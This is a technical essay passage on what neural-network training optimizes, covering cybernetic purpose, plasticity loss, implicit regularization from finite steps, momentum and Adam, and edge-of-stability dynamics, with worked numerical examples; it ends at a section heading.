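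In one respect, gradient descent is more like the ball than a skilled torpedo. Flint imagines adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom of the valley. If someone builds a wall across the slope, the ball stops there, but the robot lifts it over. Gradient descent has nothing like the robot to get it past an obstacle. A program that starts at −1 and should find the positive root never crosses the hump in the loss at 0 if it takes small steps.

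The program senses only the slope where it stands, like the amoeba that the 1943 essay classed as non-predictive. A moving target makes the limitation measurable. Suppose a loss has curvature λ and its minimum moves a distance v at every step. Just before each update the parameter trails the minimum by e, and the update removes a fraction ηλ of that gap before the minimum moves again:

e ← (1 − ηλ)e + v

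The gap settles at v/(ηλ). In the earlier example of the model wx with x = 2, the curvature λ is 4 and the learning rate η is 0.1, so if the minimum moves by v = 0.1 per step, w stays 0.25 behind. Momentum amounts to a crude prediction that the minimum will keep moving as before. If each step retains 90 per cent of the previous one, the gap shrinks to 0.025.

A critical review published with *The ground of optimization* objected more broadly that Flint's definition describes what mathematicians already call an attractor. It argued that an agent must also learn, meaning that it can steer many different worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in. Without that requirement, runaway global warming would count as a risk from optimization. Training does involve learning, but it changes the parameters and leaves the update rule the same.

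### Whose goal is it?

Taylor challenged the definition of a goal in the feedback account of purpose. If a goal is only a final condition that behaviour reaches, he argued, then a clock that happens to break down at midnight on New Year's Eve was moving towards a goal. Rosenblueth and Wiener, whose essay he was criticising, replied with the example of a car chasing a man to run him down, in a passage quoted in *The Engineering of Purpose*. They asked what important difference it would make to the analysis of the car's behaviour if sensors and machinery were steering instead of a driver.

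In a rejoinder, Taylor explained purposive behaviour by a desire for some future state and a belief that the behaviour will help bring it about. The belief and desire may be unconscious, but they must belong to the thing that is behaving. By this standard, the √2 program has no purpose of its own. The person who typed the 2 wanted the square root of two, and the program serves that person's purpose as a hammer would.

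Bedau also looks beyond the mechanism, but to benefit instead of belief. He suggests that the marble isn't goal-directed because its behaviour has no value for anyone. If people use the marble and bowl to test whether a surface is steady, the marble moves as before but is now part of a goal-directed system that includes its users. On this view, training a neural network would easily qualify as part of a system that includes the engineers and their customers.

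Both answers put the goal partly or wholly in people, which is awkward when people make mistakes. Suppose a programmer wants √3 but types 2 instead of 3. The estimates go to √2 and return there after disturbances. Taylor and Bedau can call this a malfunction. On the purely mechanical account, the system is successfully pursuing √2, and Bedau counts this against such accounts. But the mechanical account is the useful one for predicting where training will go, because the programmer's wishes affect the parameters only through the code and the data.

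The mechanical account also has trouble with goals that do not exist. With the loss log(1 + exp(−hy)) and a single training example, a larger score in the right direction always gives a lower loss, so no setting of the parameters minimizes the loss. Gradient descent keeps pushing the score in that direction, ever more slowly. Each step has a clear direction, but the process lacks the "final condition" in the 1943 definition.

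### Selection or control

Abram Demski, another AI researcher, would put training in a different category from torpedoes. His *Selection vs Control* divides optimization into two clusters. A *selection* process tries out possibilities, gets feedback on how good each one is, and outputs one of them. A *control* process, such as a heat-seeking missile, has only one path through the world, and every decision along it counts.

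Demski places stochastic gradient descent "solidly" on the selection side. The computer can evaluate any setting of the parameters at any time, and trying one setting doesn't make another better or worse. It doesn't matter if the network performs badly for a million steps if it performs well at the end, whereas a missile can't try a bad course for a while and then start again. Minibatches make the feedback imperfect, but Demski doesn't consider perfect feedback essential to selection.

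One argument against treating gradient descent as selection is that it keeps no pool of candidates and rejects nothing. It computes the slope of the loss at a single set of parameters and adjusts them, without comparing two finished alternatives. It arguably selects among the small steps it might take, but only in the sense that a thermostat selects between on and off. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from the results of its own actions, the current parameters also determine which data arrive next, so earlier choices change later ones.

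Demski concedes part of this, describing local search as something like a controller inside a search, because every evaluation takes computing time and the searcher has to decide where to go next. The essay ends by suggesting that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a process instead of two kinds of process. That seems right for training. A researcher can treat a whole run as one trial when choosing among finished networks, and as a controller when studying what happens within the run.

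The claim that all options stay available is not just a matter of classification, though. An engineer can load any parameters at any time, but it is an empirical question whether gradient descent can still reach good ones after first going somewhere else.

### Temporary faults with lasting effects

Children who have cataracts during a certain period of early life can still have poor sight after surgery. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, gave neural networks a similar impairment. They trained a network to classify 32-by-32-pixel photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. For the first part of training, they blurred each picture by shrinking it to 8 by 8 pixels and enlarging it again. They then restored the sharp pictures and trained for 160 more *epochs*, or passes through the data, as many as an unimpaired network received.

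If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network never caught up, and its final error rate was as much as three times the normal one. In another experiment, Achille and colleagues blurred the pictures for only 40 epochs, at different points in training. The damage was greatest when the blur began at around epoch 30, and a late blur did little or no harm. They found critical periods in several types of network, with both constant and falling learning rates, and with the Adam optimizer. The damage was greater in deeper networks. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) found the same effect of depth in networks that combine data from two sensors.

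Networks recovered quickly from some faults, such as a period of training on upside-down pictures or scrambled category labels. Replacing the pictures with random noise did less damage than blurring them, even though noise contains no information about the pictures. Achille and colleagues explain that blurred pictures falsely teach the network that images have no fine detail. Networks trained on blurred pictures came to depend mostly on their top layer, and this dependence hardly changed if the sharp pictures returned too late.

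So a large disturbance may do no lasting harm while a milder one does permanent damage, unlike in a simple thermostat. But these experiments measured accuracy on new pictures, whereas the feedback loop acts on the training loss. Achille and colleagues think that the impaired networks memorised labels case by case. Such a network can have a very low training loss, in which case the loop has corrected the error it acts on but settled on a solution that works less well on new pictures, much as the √2 program can settle at −√2.

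### Losing the ability to follow a new target

A torpedo should be able to follow a ship through any number of turns. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, tested whether networks could do something similar. They paired off a thousand categories of photograph to make a long series of tasks, such as telling cats from houses and then stop signs from school buses, and trained one network on each task in turn. The tasks were equally hard on average, so any decline in accuracy meant the network was getting worse at learning, which researchers call *loss of plasticity*.

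On early tasks the networks classified up to 88 per cent of new pictures correctly. By the 2,000th task they did about as well as a linear model, or worse, at every learning rate tested. In a second experiment, Dohare and colleagues trained a network on a growing set of categories, adding five at a time and keeping the old ones. With all 100 included, its accuracy was 5 per cent below that of a network trained from scratch on the same categories.

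The most striking failure happened even though the target stayed the same. A simulated ant-like robot learned to walk on a floor with constant friction, using a standard reinforcement-learning method. It improved for about 3 million steps of training and then got worse, and after 20 million it failed every time it tried to walk. Most of the hidden units in its network had become inactive, which can keep even a large output error from reaching the weights beneath them.

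Dohare and colleagues concluded that gradient descent is not enough and that lasting learning needs a random component. Their remedy, *continual backpropagation*, resets a tiny fraction of little-used units at random during training. It worked best, but their own results make the conclusion look too strong. Gradient descent on a loss with an added penalty for large weights kept the photograph-sorting network improving over at least 5,000 tasks. *FIRE* (2026) notes that purely linear networks don't lose plasticity. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) found much less loss of plasticity when one task blended slowly into the next.

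Language models have a practical version of this test, because developers first train them on a huge body of text and then *fine-tune* them on a smaller set of examples, such as examples of following instructions. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared copies of OLMo-1B, a model with a billion parameters, saved at different stages of its initial training. Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. But after fine-tuning on one set of instructions, the 3-trillion-token copy scored up to 3 per cent lower than the 2.3-trillion-token copy on a test of following instructions, and it also did worse on general reasoning questions. Models with 7 billion parameters showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens.

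Springer and colleagues also trained much smaller models and added random noise to their weights. The same amount of noise did more harm the longer a model had trained. They did not train the models further after adding the noise, so this measures the damage from a disturbance, not whether the loop can repair it. Part of the fine-tuning result likewise reflects forgetting old abilities rather than being unable to learn new ones.

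Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, separated the two more clearly. They trained models of 5 million to 314 million parameters (not counting those that encode the vocabulary) on eight languages in rotation, with 5 billion tokens of each at a time. After every full cycle they copied the model, trained the copy on Vietnamese, which was not among the eight, and recorded how quickly its loss on new Vietnamese text fell. At first, training on the other languages helped most of the models learn Vietnamese. Eventually every model learned it more slowly, starting after the first cycle for the smallest and after the seventh for one with 83 million parameters. Three small models also slowed down when they trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages, so the slowdown doesn't require a changing target.

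These effects were small, often about one per cent, and far milder than the collapse of the walking robot. Their cause is also less clear. The 12-million-parameter model had some of the worst losses of plasticity, but its share of inactive units did not rise after the fifth cycle. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues fitted a formula in which doubling a model's size delays the onset by a factor of about 1.8. For a 7-billion-parameter model, it predicts an onset at roughly 9 trillion tokens. Llama-3-8B, which is about that size, was trained on 15 trillion. That would put it well past the predicted onset, but the formula was fitted to models less than a twentieth as large.

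## How does a finite step size change the objective?

A training procedure can depart from its stated loss in three ways. It can settle where the loss is not at a minimum, favour some minima over others with exactly the same loss, or take a different path to the point where smooth descent on the loss would have ended. The procedure is regulating something other than its loss only in the first two cases, where it settles somewhere else.

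Step size alone can make training depart from the path of steepest descent on the loss. The gradient gives the direction of steepest descent at one point, but a finite step keeps going in that direction after the slope has changed. Smaller steps follow the slope more closely, but no computer can take infinitely small ones. This raises the question of whether the actual steps can be described as descent on some other function, called an *effective objective*.

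### Matching one step to a smooth path

*Gradient flow* is the smooth version of gradient descent, in which the parameters move continuously at the rate dw/dt = −∇L(w). Let g be the gradient at the starting point and H the matrix of second derivatives there. After a short time η, gradient flow has taken the parameters to

w − ηg + ½η²Hg + terms of order η³

The term ½η²Hg appears because the slope changes along the way. A gradient descent step goes to w − ηg, without that term.

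Numerical analysts usually ask how far a computed solution strays from the equation it was meant to solve. *Backward error analysis* asks which slightly different equation the computed solution does solve. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, applied it to gradient descent. Suppose the steps follow gradient flow on L + ηR, where R is an unknown function. After time η, that flow reaches

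w − ηg − η²∇R + ½η²Hg + terms of order η³

This matches w − ηg if ∇R = ½Hg. The gradient of ‖∇L‖² is 2Hg, so R must be ¼‖∇L‖², and the *modified loss* is

L(w) + (η/4)‖∇L(w)‖²

A single step now differs from the smooth path by order η³ instead of η². The steps behave as if the loss included a penalty on steep slopes, although the program does not contain this second term.

The quadratic loss ½Sx², where x is the parameter, shows how good the match is. Let S = 4 and η = 0.1, as for the model wx with an input of 2. The gradient is 4x, so the penalty is 0.025 × 16x² = 0.4x². Adding it to the loss, 2x², gives 2.4x², which has a curvature of 4.8. From x = 1, a gradient descent step lands on 0.6. Gradient flow for a time of 0.1 reaches 0.670 on the original loss and 0.619 on the modified one. To land exactly on 0.6, the curvature would have to be −ln(0.6)/0.1, or 5.11. The exact formula is the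 series S + ηS²/2 + η²S³/3 + …, and the modified loss keeps the first two terms. (If η were above 0.25, the step would jump over the minimum, which no smooth descent in one dimension can do, so the approximation fails at large steps.)

The penalty leaves every stationary point of L stationary. The gradient of the modified loss is

(I + (η/2)H)∇L

where I is the identity matrix, and this is zero wherever ∇L is zero. A minimum of L also remains a minimum, because the penalty is zero there and cannot be negative anywhere else. The formula can produce extra stationary points where H has an eigenvalue of −2/η, but they are artefacts of the approximation. The actual update is −η∇L, so it vanishes only where ∇L does. When each update uses all the training data, a finite step size therefore doesn't move any resting point. Barrett and Dherin add that the penalty doesn't help training escape from a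 poor local minimum either.

### Ending at a different minimum

A penalty that is zero at every minimum can still affect which minimum training reaches. Barrett and Dherin illustrate this with a model that multiplies its input by two parameters, a and b. If the input and the correct output are both 1, the loss is ½(1 − ab)², which is zero everywhere on the curve ab = 1.

Gradient flow keeps the quantity a² − b² constant for the whole run. A gradient descent step multiplies it by 1 − η²(1 − ab)². So finite steps make a and b more equal in size, but only while there is still an error to correct. Starting from a = 2 and b = −1, training ends at these points:

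| Procedure | Final a | Final b | a² + b² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | 1.82 | 0.55 | 3.61 |
| Gradient descent, η = 0.1 | 1.71 | 0.59 | 3.26 |
| Gradient descent, η = 0.2 | 1.52 | 0.66 | 2.73 |

All three have zero loss. On the curve ab = 1, a² + b² equals the sharpness of the loss (its largest curvature), so training with the larger learning rate ends at a flatter minimum. The modified loss predicts this because, for this model, it equals the original loss times 1 + (η/2)(a² + b²), so for a given error it is lower where a² + b² is smaller.

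In small image classifiers, Barrett and Dherin found that larger learning rates were associated with flatter minima and higher test accuracy. Because the learning rate affects many things besides the squared-gradient penalty, they also added the penalty directly to the loss and trained with a small learning rate. This raised test accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is better evidence that the penalty itself can help.

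### Minibatches can move the minimum

*On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Smith, Dherin and colleagues, 2021) extends the analysis to minibatches. It assumes that training visits each of m batches once per epoch, and calculates where the parameters end up on average over all possible orders of the batches.

An epoch with two batches shows where the new penalty comes from. Let the batches' gradients at the start of the epoch be g₁ and g₂, and their matrices of second derivatives H₁ and H₂. If batch 1 goes first, SGD computes the gradient of batch 2 after the parameters have moved, which adds η²H₂g₁ to the total movement. The opposite order adds η²H₁g₂. Averaged over the two orders, the total movement includes half of each term.

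Gradient flow on the average loss, run for the same total time, contains those two terms and also ½η²H₁g₁ and ½η²H₂g₂. The real epoch lacks the last two because each batch takes only one step, so its gradient has no chance to respond to its own effect. A penalty has to cancel them, and for m batches it comes to

L(w) + (η/4m) Σ ‖∇L_k(w)‖², summed over the m batches

The penalty is η/4 times the mean squared length of the minibatch gradients. It is the sum of the earlier penalty, (η/4)‖∇L‖², and η/4 times the mean squared gradient noise. The noise need not be zero at a minimum of L, so using minibatches can change where training settles.

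Suppose the two batch losses are

L₁ = ½(x − 1)² and L₂ = (3/2)(x + 1)²

The average of the two batch losses has a slope of 2x + 1, so its minimum is at x = −0.5. The batch gradients there are −1.5 and 1.5, which cancel in the average but not in the penalty. With η = 0.1, the penalty adds 0.25x + 0.2 to the slope, so the modified loss has its minimum where 2.25x + 1.2 = 0, at x = −0.533.

This example can be solved exactly. A step on L₁ turns x into 0.9x + 0.1, and a step on L₂ turns x into 0.7x − 0.3. An epoch therefore ends at 0.63x − 0.23 if L₁ goes first and at 0.63x − 0.17 if L₂ does. The average of the two is 0.63x − 0.2, which leaves x unchanged at −0.541. The modified loss therefore gives the correct direction for the shift and most of its distance. The shift is towards −1, the minimum of L₂, because a step on L₂ undoes 30 per cent of the preceding step on L₁, while a step on L₁ undoes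 only 10 per cent of the preceding step on L₂.

The shift depends on the shuffling. If each step used one of the two batches, picked independently at random, the average step would be exactly −η(2x + 1) and x would average −0.5. Smith and colleagues' result applies to epochs in which every example appears once.

If a model can fit every training example perfectly, all the minibatch gradients vanish at the same parameters, and the penalty does not move the minimum. A language model cannot fit every example perfectly when the next word is unpredictable. In the tea and coffee example, even the best predictor has a nonzero gradient on every example, so the penalty can move the minimum.

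Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the main weakness of their derivation is its assumption that mη is small, since m, the number of batches in an epoch, is usually large. In the two-batch example mη is 0.2, but it would be 5 for 50,000 examples in batches of 100 with η = 0.01. The terms that the formula leaves out may then matter as much as the one it keeps. Their experiments are somewhat reassuring, because adding the penalty explicitly closed the gap in test accuracy between small and large learning rates.

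In *Implicit Regularization of Mini-Batch Training in Graph Neural Networks*, Wang, Vaysse and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the noise penalty. They trained networks to classify the nodes of a large graph, such as one linking products that are bought together. They split the graph at random into pieces, then either made an update after each piece or added up the gradients from all the pieces and made a single update. Combining the gradients removes only the noise term from the modified loss. With plain stochastic gradient descent, test accuracy was 77.7 per cent with separate updates and 70.9 per cent with combined updates. With Adam, the difference almost disappeared, at 83.2 against 83.0 per cent.

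The result for plain descent fits the theory but doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. The accuracy might come from the parameters moving further, as they do with several small updates compared with one combined update at the same learning rate. It is clearer that the choice of batches in this experiment changes the stated loss as well as the penalty. Cutting the graph into pieces removes links between nodes, so the average of the piece losses is no longer the loss of the whole graph.

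### When many solutions have the same loss

*Learning the identity* (Arditi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies the choice among equally good solutions to a seemingly simple task. A network has to return its input unchanged, but random noise corrupts the answers in its training data. The network has two layers, each of which adds a learned correction to its input. It returns its input exactly if both corrections are zero, but also if the first layer doubles the input and the second halves it. In many dimensions, infinitely many pairs of matrices cancel out in this way.

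In one dimension, the two layers multiply by a and b, and the best solutions again lie on the curve ab = 1. Training quickly reached the curve, then drifted slowly along it until a and b were both 1 or both −1. Arditi and colleagues explain the drift by adding η/4 times the average squared minibatch gradient to the loss. On the curve, this average is 4(a² + 1/a²), which is lowest at those two points.

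The balancing rule from the previous example gives the same answer without approximation. For the squared error that Arditi and colleagues used, each step multiplies the imbalance a² − b² by 1 − 4η²x²r², where η is the learning rate, x is the input and r is the prediction error on that example. With clean answers, r goes to zero and the balancing stops early, but noisy answers keep r from settling at zero, so the balancing continues until a² = b². At their learning rate of 0.01, each step removes about 0.04 per cent of the imbalance once training has reached the curve.

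With 16 dimensions and unequal noise, the first layer should scale each direction by the fourth root of its noise variance, and the second layer should undo the scaling. For example, if the noise variance is 1/16, the first layer halves the signal and the second doubles it. The trained networks closely matched this rule, even though networks without any scaling would have worked equally well.

The solution also depends on the network's parameterization. When Arditi and colleagues replaced each matrix of corrections with a product of two matrices, the corrections shrank to zero, even though the network could still compute the same set of functions.

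The formula's reliability is less clear. *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent* (2023) points out that each minibatch step approximates gradient flow on that batch's own modified loss. Arditi and colleagues average those modified losses over all batches, but descending the averaged loss need not give the same result as averaging the separate descents. In the two-batch example with independent random draws, the averaged formula still puts the minimum at −0.533, while x averages −0.5. The formula's success in the identity task therefore depends on how random fluctuations act in that task. Arditi and colleagues say they don't know when the formula predicts the outcome correctly, and they found discrepancies when the inputs and the noise varied most along different directions.

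### Momentum and Adam

Written in terms of the present gradient and all the past ones, the update with momentum is

w ← w − η(g_t + βg_{t−1} + β²g_{t−2} + …)

If β = 0.9 and the gradient stays constant, the steps grow to ten times the length they would have without momentum. Cattaneo and Shigida (2025), in *How Memory in Optimization Algorithms Implicitly Modifies the Loss*, worked out what else this memory does. They replaced every past gradient with the gradient at the current position, then calculated the correction that this replacement requires. If the slope has been getting gentler, the old gradients are larger than the current one and lengthen the step. If it has been getting steeper, they shorten it. So momentum speeds up movement towards gentle slopes and slows movement towards steep ones, as if the loss contained the extra term

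ηβ/(2(1 − β)²) × ‖∇L‖²

For β = 0.9, this is 45η‖∇L‖². The finite step length adds 2.5η‖∇L‖², so the total is 19 times the penalty for plain gradient descent with steps of the same length. With minibatches, gradient noise adds a further term.

A follow-up paper, *Modified Loss of Momentum Gradient Descent* (Cattaneo and Shigida, 2026), proves a stronger result for full-batch training with small enough steps. Training settles into steps that exactly match plain gradient descent on some modified loss, although that loss has no simple formula. For a quadratic with curvature S, the paper's formula requires ηS to be below (1 − √β)², which is about 0.0026 for β = 0.9, but momentum still converges for values up to 3.8. Above 0.0026, the parameter swings past the minimum and back, so its next position depends on its velocity and no loss that depends only on position can reproduce the path.

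Adam, the optimizer behind most language models, keeps two memories for each parameter. One is an average of recent gradients, which fades at a rate set by β₁. The other is an average of their squares, which fades at a rate set by β₂. Each update divides the first average by the square root of the second. *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) had already extended backward error analysis to this method. The 2025 analysis of memory separates out what the two averages contribute. For full-batch training without weight decay, they add

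η(β₁/(1 − β₁) − β₂/(1 − β₂)) × ‖∇L‖₁

to the loss, where ‖∇L‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the slopes. The two memories have opposite effects because old, steep gradients lengthen the step when they are on top of the fraction and shorten it when they are underneath. With the common settings β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, the bracket is 9 − 999 = −990. The minus sign means that Adam's memory favours steep regions. With β₂ = 0.95, which many language-model developers use, the bracket is only −10.

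The larger figure may be unreliable, because the calculation assumes that parameters hardly move over the period being averaged. A β₂ of 0.999 averages over roughly the last thousand steps, and with η = 0.001, a parameter that kept moving in one direction would travel a distance of about 1 in that time. Cattaneo and Shigida also analysed Lion, an optimizer that uses only the sign of an average of gradients. Lion's memory has almost none of this effect, which they suggest may partly explain why Lion does better than Adam on new data in many tasks.

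Minibatches can reverse the effect of β₂. *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam* (Cattaneo and Shigida, 2026) compares the batch size with the *noise scale*, the total variance of the gradients of single examples divided by the squared length of the average gradient. With β₁ fixed at 0.9, the effect reverses at a batch size of about twice the noise scale. Raising β₂ makes Adam favour steep regions more when batches are much larger than this, and avoid them when batches are much smaller.

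Cattaneo and Shigida tested this prediction on a language model with 280 million parameters, trained on about 25 billion tokens with a small or a large batch size. As predicted, sharpness changed with β₂ in opposite directions at the two batch sizes. In a smaller network trained until it overfitted, a higher β₂ mostly improved predictions of new text when batches were small, but gradually became a disadvantage as batches grew. The derivation drops several terms, so they trust it for the direction of the effect but not its size. Even so, changing only the batch size may switch the objective from penalizing steepness to rewarding it.

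### Estimating a penalty from the updates

Many training techniques are too complicated for this kind of algebra. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (Rudoler, Tan and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring the hidden penalty instead. The method, *gradient matching*, assumes that the trained parameters minimise L + R, where R is an unknown penalty, so the two gradients must cancel and ∇R = −∇L. A researcher picks a family of candidate penalties, such as λ‖w‖² with λ unknown, and finds the member whose gradient is closest to −∇L. The method can also use steps taken during training, by comparing the actual update with the one the loss alone would have produced.

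As a first check, Rudoler and colleagues trained networks with two known penalties on the size of the weights and tried to recover the strength of each. The method worked well for moderate strengths. Very weak penalties had too little effect to measure well, and strong ones pushed so many weights close to zero that the two penalties became hard to tell apart.

Barrett and Dherin's penalty, with its factor of η/4, can also be recovered, but only by comparing full-batch gradient descent with gradient flow, an idealised procedure that nobody runs. The full-batch update is exactly −η∇L, so comparing it with −η∇L shows no difference. The "deviation from the loss" is therefore a deviation from gradient flow.

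*Early stopping*, which means ending training before the loss reaches its minimum, was a harder test. In theory, stopping early on a linear model with 10 parameters has the same result as adding a certain quadratic penalty to the loss. This penalty is described by a symmetric matrix with 55 separate entries, but one trained model gives only 10 equations. Rudoler and colleagues recovered the whole matrix by combining models trained on different datasets. They then used a single model and allowed only the 10 diagonal entries to vary. This produced the wrong matrix, but training to completion with it as a penalty gave the same parameters as stopping early.

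The method did poorly on *dropout*, a technique that switches off random units during training. Researchers often compare dropout to a penalty on squared weights, and have proved that the two are closely related for linear models. But in networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, the best such penalty explained only a small part of the remaining gradient. When Rudoler and colleagues replaced dropout with the fitted penalty and retrained, the networks didn't match the originals on new images.

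From a single trained model, the method cannot determine more unknowns than the model has parameters. If two candidate penalties have nearly parallel gradients, it cannot determine how much of each is present. The method also suits only techniques that an engineer can remove, since testing a fitted penalty means training with it in place of the original technique.

### When does a penalty count as an objective?

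Some candidate penalty will always fit best, and even a perfect fit doesn't show that the feedback loop regulates that penalty. For example, if the model is wx, the input is 2 and the right answer is 6, two steps of η = 0.1 take w from 0 to 1.92. Adding a penalty of 1.125w² to the loss would put its minimum at exactly 1.92, so gradient matching would give a perfect fit. But if someone moves w to 1 and restarts training, w passes 1.92 and continues to 3. A third step would also have changed the fitted penalty to 0.55w², so the penalty describes when training stopped.

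A more demanding test is to fix the function in advance and check whether it predicts where training goes from new starting points and after disturbances. The loss with the minibatch penalty passes this test in the two-batch example. Training brings x back to near −0.541 from any starting value, and the modified loss predicts this better than the stated loss does. The feedback in this example has a different target from the stated loss, so it is fair to call the modified loss an effective objective.

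The case for calling the full-batch penalty a second objective is weaker. The penalty predicts the path training takes, but it is zero wherever the loss gradient is zero, so it influences that path without adding a target of its own. In the model with parameters a and b, it brought them closer to equal but not all the way, and how close they got depended on where they started. In the identity task, by contrast, noisy answers kept the balancing going until a² = b² from every starting point that Arditi and colleagues plotted. Balance there behaves like a second objective that takes effect once there is no error left to correct.

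The second objective depends partly on how the programmer wrote the network, whereas the stated loss depends only on what the network computes. Splitting each matrix into two changed which solution training reached. All the solutions compute the same function, so "training prefers simple functions" is too loose a description of such a result.

Sometimes there is no modified objective, because no function has the correction as its gradient at every point. Cattaneo and Shigida show that this happens with momentum. At higher accuracy than the first correction, the smooth flow that tracks momentum is in general not descent on any loss, even though its discrete steps are descent on one. Whether momentum has a modified loss can therefore depend on whether the analysis uses discrete steps or continuous time.

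Engineers usually lower the learning rate η towards zero during a run. In the two-batch example, this brings the resting point back to −0.5, because the penalty shrinks along with η. But it does not reverse movement between solutions of equal loss. If a and b have become equal by the time η falls, they stay equal, because the loss has no slope along the curve to separate them.

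## What does training regulate when its steps are large?

The gradient-norm penalty and similar corrections describe training only while its steps are small enough to follow a smooth path. On the quadratic loss ½Sx², which has curvature S everywhere, one step of gradient descent is

x ← (1 − ηS)x

With η = 0.1, a curvature of 5 halves x at each step. A curvature of 15 also halves x but flips its sign, so x crosses the minimum at every step while getting closer to it. At a curvature of 20, x jumps between the same two points forever. At 21, each jump is 10 per cent longer than the last, and after 50 steps x is 117 times as far from the minimum as it started. The dividing line between convergence and divergence is S = 2/η, where each step multiplies x by −1.

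The light-seeking machine in the 1943 essay failed in the same way. Its corrections were in the right direction but too strong, which the essay called undamped feedback. On a quadratic loss with many parameters, the whole run diverges if the curvature in even one direction exceeds 2/η, so the quantity to track is the sharpness, the largest curvature.

### Sharpness settles near 2/η

Traditional theory explains successful training by assuming that the sharpness stays below 2/η. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, measured the sharpness and found that it did not stay below this value. They used the whole training set for every step. Engineers almost never do this, but it removes gradient noise, so any odd behaviour has to come from the steps themselves.

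In one run, a network with two hidden layers learned to classify 5,000 photographs with η = 0.01, so 2/η was 200. The sharpness rose as the loss fell, a tendency called *progressive sharpening*. Once the sharpness passed 200, the parameters began to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction, a little further each time, just as they would on a quadratic. After about 215 steps, the swings were big enough to make the loss jump. The loss then came back down, instead of diverging as it would have on a quadratic, and kept falling unevenly for the rest of training while the sharpness hovered at or just above 200. Cohen and colleagues called this regime the *edge of stability*.

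They found it in several kinds of network and with two different losses. Momentum raises the limit to (2 + 2β)/η, and when they used it, the sharpness levelled off at that higher value. When they cut the learning rate η from 2/200 to 2/300 in the middle of a run, a network that had settled at a sharpness of 200 immediately began to sharpen again, and stopped only when it reached the new limit of 300.

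Training can avoid the edge by taking tiny steps, but this is slow. In one image classifier, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to about 2,228 when the steps were small enough to approximate gradient flow, so avoiding the edge would have required keeping η below 0.0009. In a smaller example, training took 3,700 steps at a learning rate that never reached the edge and 1,000 at a larger one.

Progressive sharpening is weaker in very wide networks, in shallow ones and on easy tasks. With the cross-entropy loss, the sharpness usually drops near the end of training, when the network assigns high probability to its predictions. Researchers still have no accepted explanation for progressive sharpening, but they know more about what stops it at 2/η.

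### Why the oscillations don't run away

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, found the explanation in the third derivatives of the loss, which a quadratic doesn't have. In a neural network, the sharpness S varies from place to place, so it has a gradient of its own, ∇S. Suppose the parameters are a distance x up the side of a valley. Let w̄ be the point below them on the valley floor and u the sharpest direction, which runs across the valley. The gradient at their actual position is

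∇L(w̄ + xu) = ∇L(w̄) + xSu + ½x²∇S + smaller terms

The first term is the slope along the valley floor. The second sends the parameters back across the valley and causes the overshoot. It changes sign with x, so it nearly cancels over two steps that start from opposite sides. The third term contains x², so it has the same sign on both sides and its effect accumulates. Gradient descent subtracts the gradient, so this term moves the parameters towards lower sharpness.

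Suppose the valley's walls get gentler towards one end. The walls don't affect the slope along the floor, but partway up a wall, the ground also slopes down towards the gentler end. Parameters that bounce between the walls therefore drift towards that end, and they drift faster when they bounce higher.

This gives a repeating cycle:

1. The sharpness is below 2/η, the oscillation is small, and progressive sharpening raises the sharpness.
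2. The sharpness passes 2/η and the oscillation grows exponentially.
3. The oscillation becomes large enough for the third term to outweigh progressive sharpening, so the sharpness falls.
4. The sharpness drops below 2/η and the oscillation shrinks, which lets progressive sharpening take over again.

In the talk *How Does Gradient Descent Work?*, Cohen (2026) called this a "negative feedback loop" and concluded that the usual explanation reverses cause and effect. Gradient descent converges because it keeps the curvature small, not because the curvature happens to be small.

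### The cycle with two parameters

A loss with only two parameters is enough to produce the cycle:

L = ½yx² − cy

Here x is the position across the valley and y is the curvature of its walls. As long as x is much smaller than y, the sharpness is almost exactly y. The term −cy, with c positive, makes the loss fall as y rises, which supplies the progressive sharpening. The gradient descent updates are

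x ← (1 − ηy)x

y ← y + η(c − ½x²)

The oscillation keeps a constant size only if 1 − ηy = −1, so y = 2/η. The sharpness y stays constant only if ½x² = c, so |x| = √(2c). At this balance point, x jumps between √(2c) and −√(2c) while the sharpness stays at 2/η.

The midpoint of the two positions, where x = 0, is not a stationary point of the loss. The loss still has a slope of −c in the y direction there, so smooth descent would keep increasing y indefinitely. No single step at the balance point is zero, but two successive steps cancel, so training stops moving on average. The midpoint is therefore a resting point of training, even without gradient noise.

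With η = 0.1 and c = 0.5, the balance point is at y = 20 and |x| = 1. Starting from x = 0.1 and y = 20, the updates give:

| Step | Size of x | Sharpness y | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 20.0 | y rises |
| 33 | 1.12 | 21.4 | y starts to fall |
| 43 | 2.89 | 19.7 | x starts to shrink |
| 51 | 0.99 | 18.1 | y starts to rise |

By about step 91, y is back at 20 and x has shrunk to roughly 0.012, much smaller than its starting value, so y has longer to rise before the oscillation can stop it, and the next cycle is bigger. In this model, the sharpness circles 2/η in a slowly widening spiral and never settles. In the smooth version that Damian and colleagues analysed, the cycles stay the same size. That version has the same form as the predator-prey equations, with the oscillation as the predator and the sharpness as the prey. Over each of its cycles, the sharpness averages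 2/η and x² averages 2c. These are the values at the balance point, although the system never comes to rest there. In real networks the first big swings usually die down, so some effect that this model leaves out must damp them.

A real network also has many other directions in which the loss can fall. Damian and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, full-batch training stays close to a procedure that minimizes the loss while keeping the sharpness at or below 2/η. Their analysis assumes that progressive sharpening continues and that only one direction is at the limit.

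### The central flow

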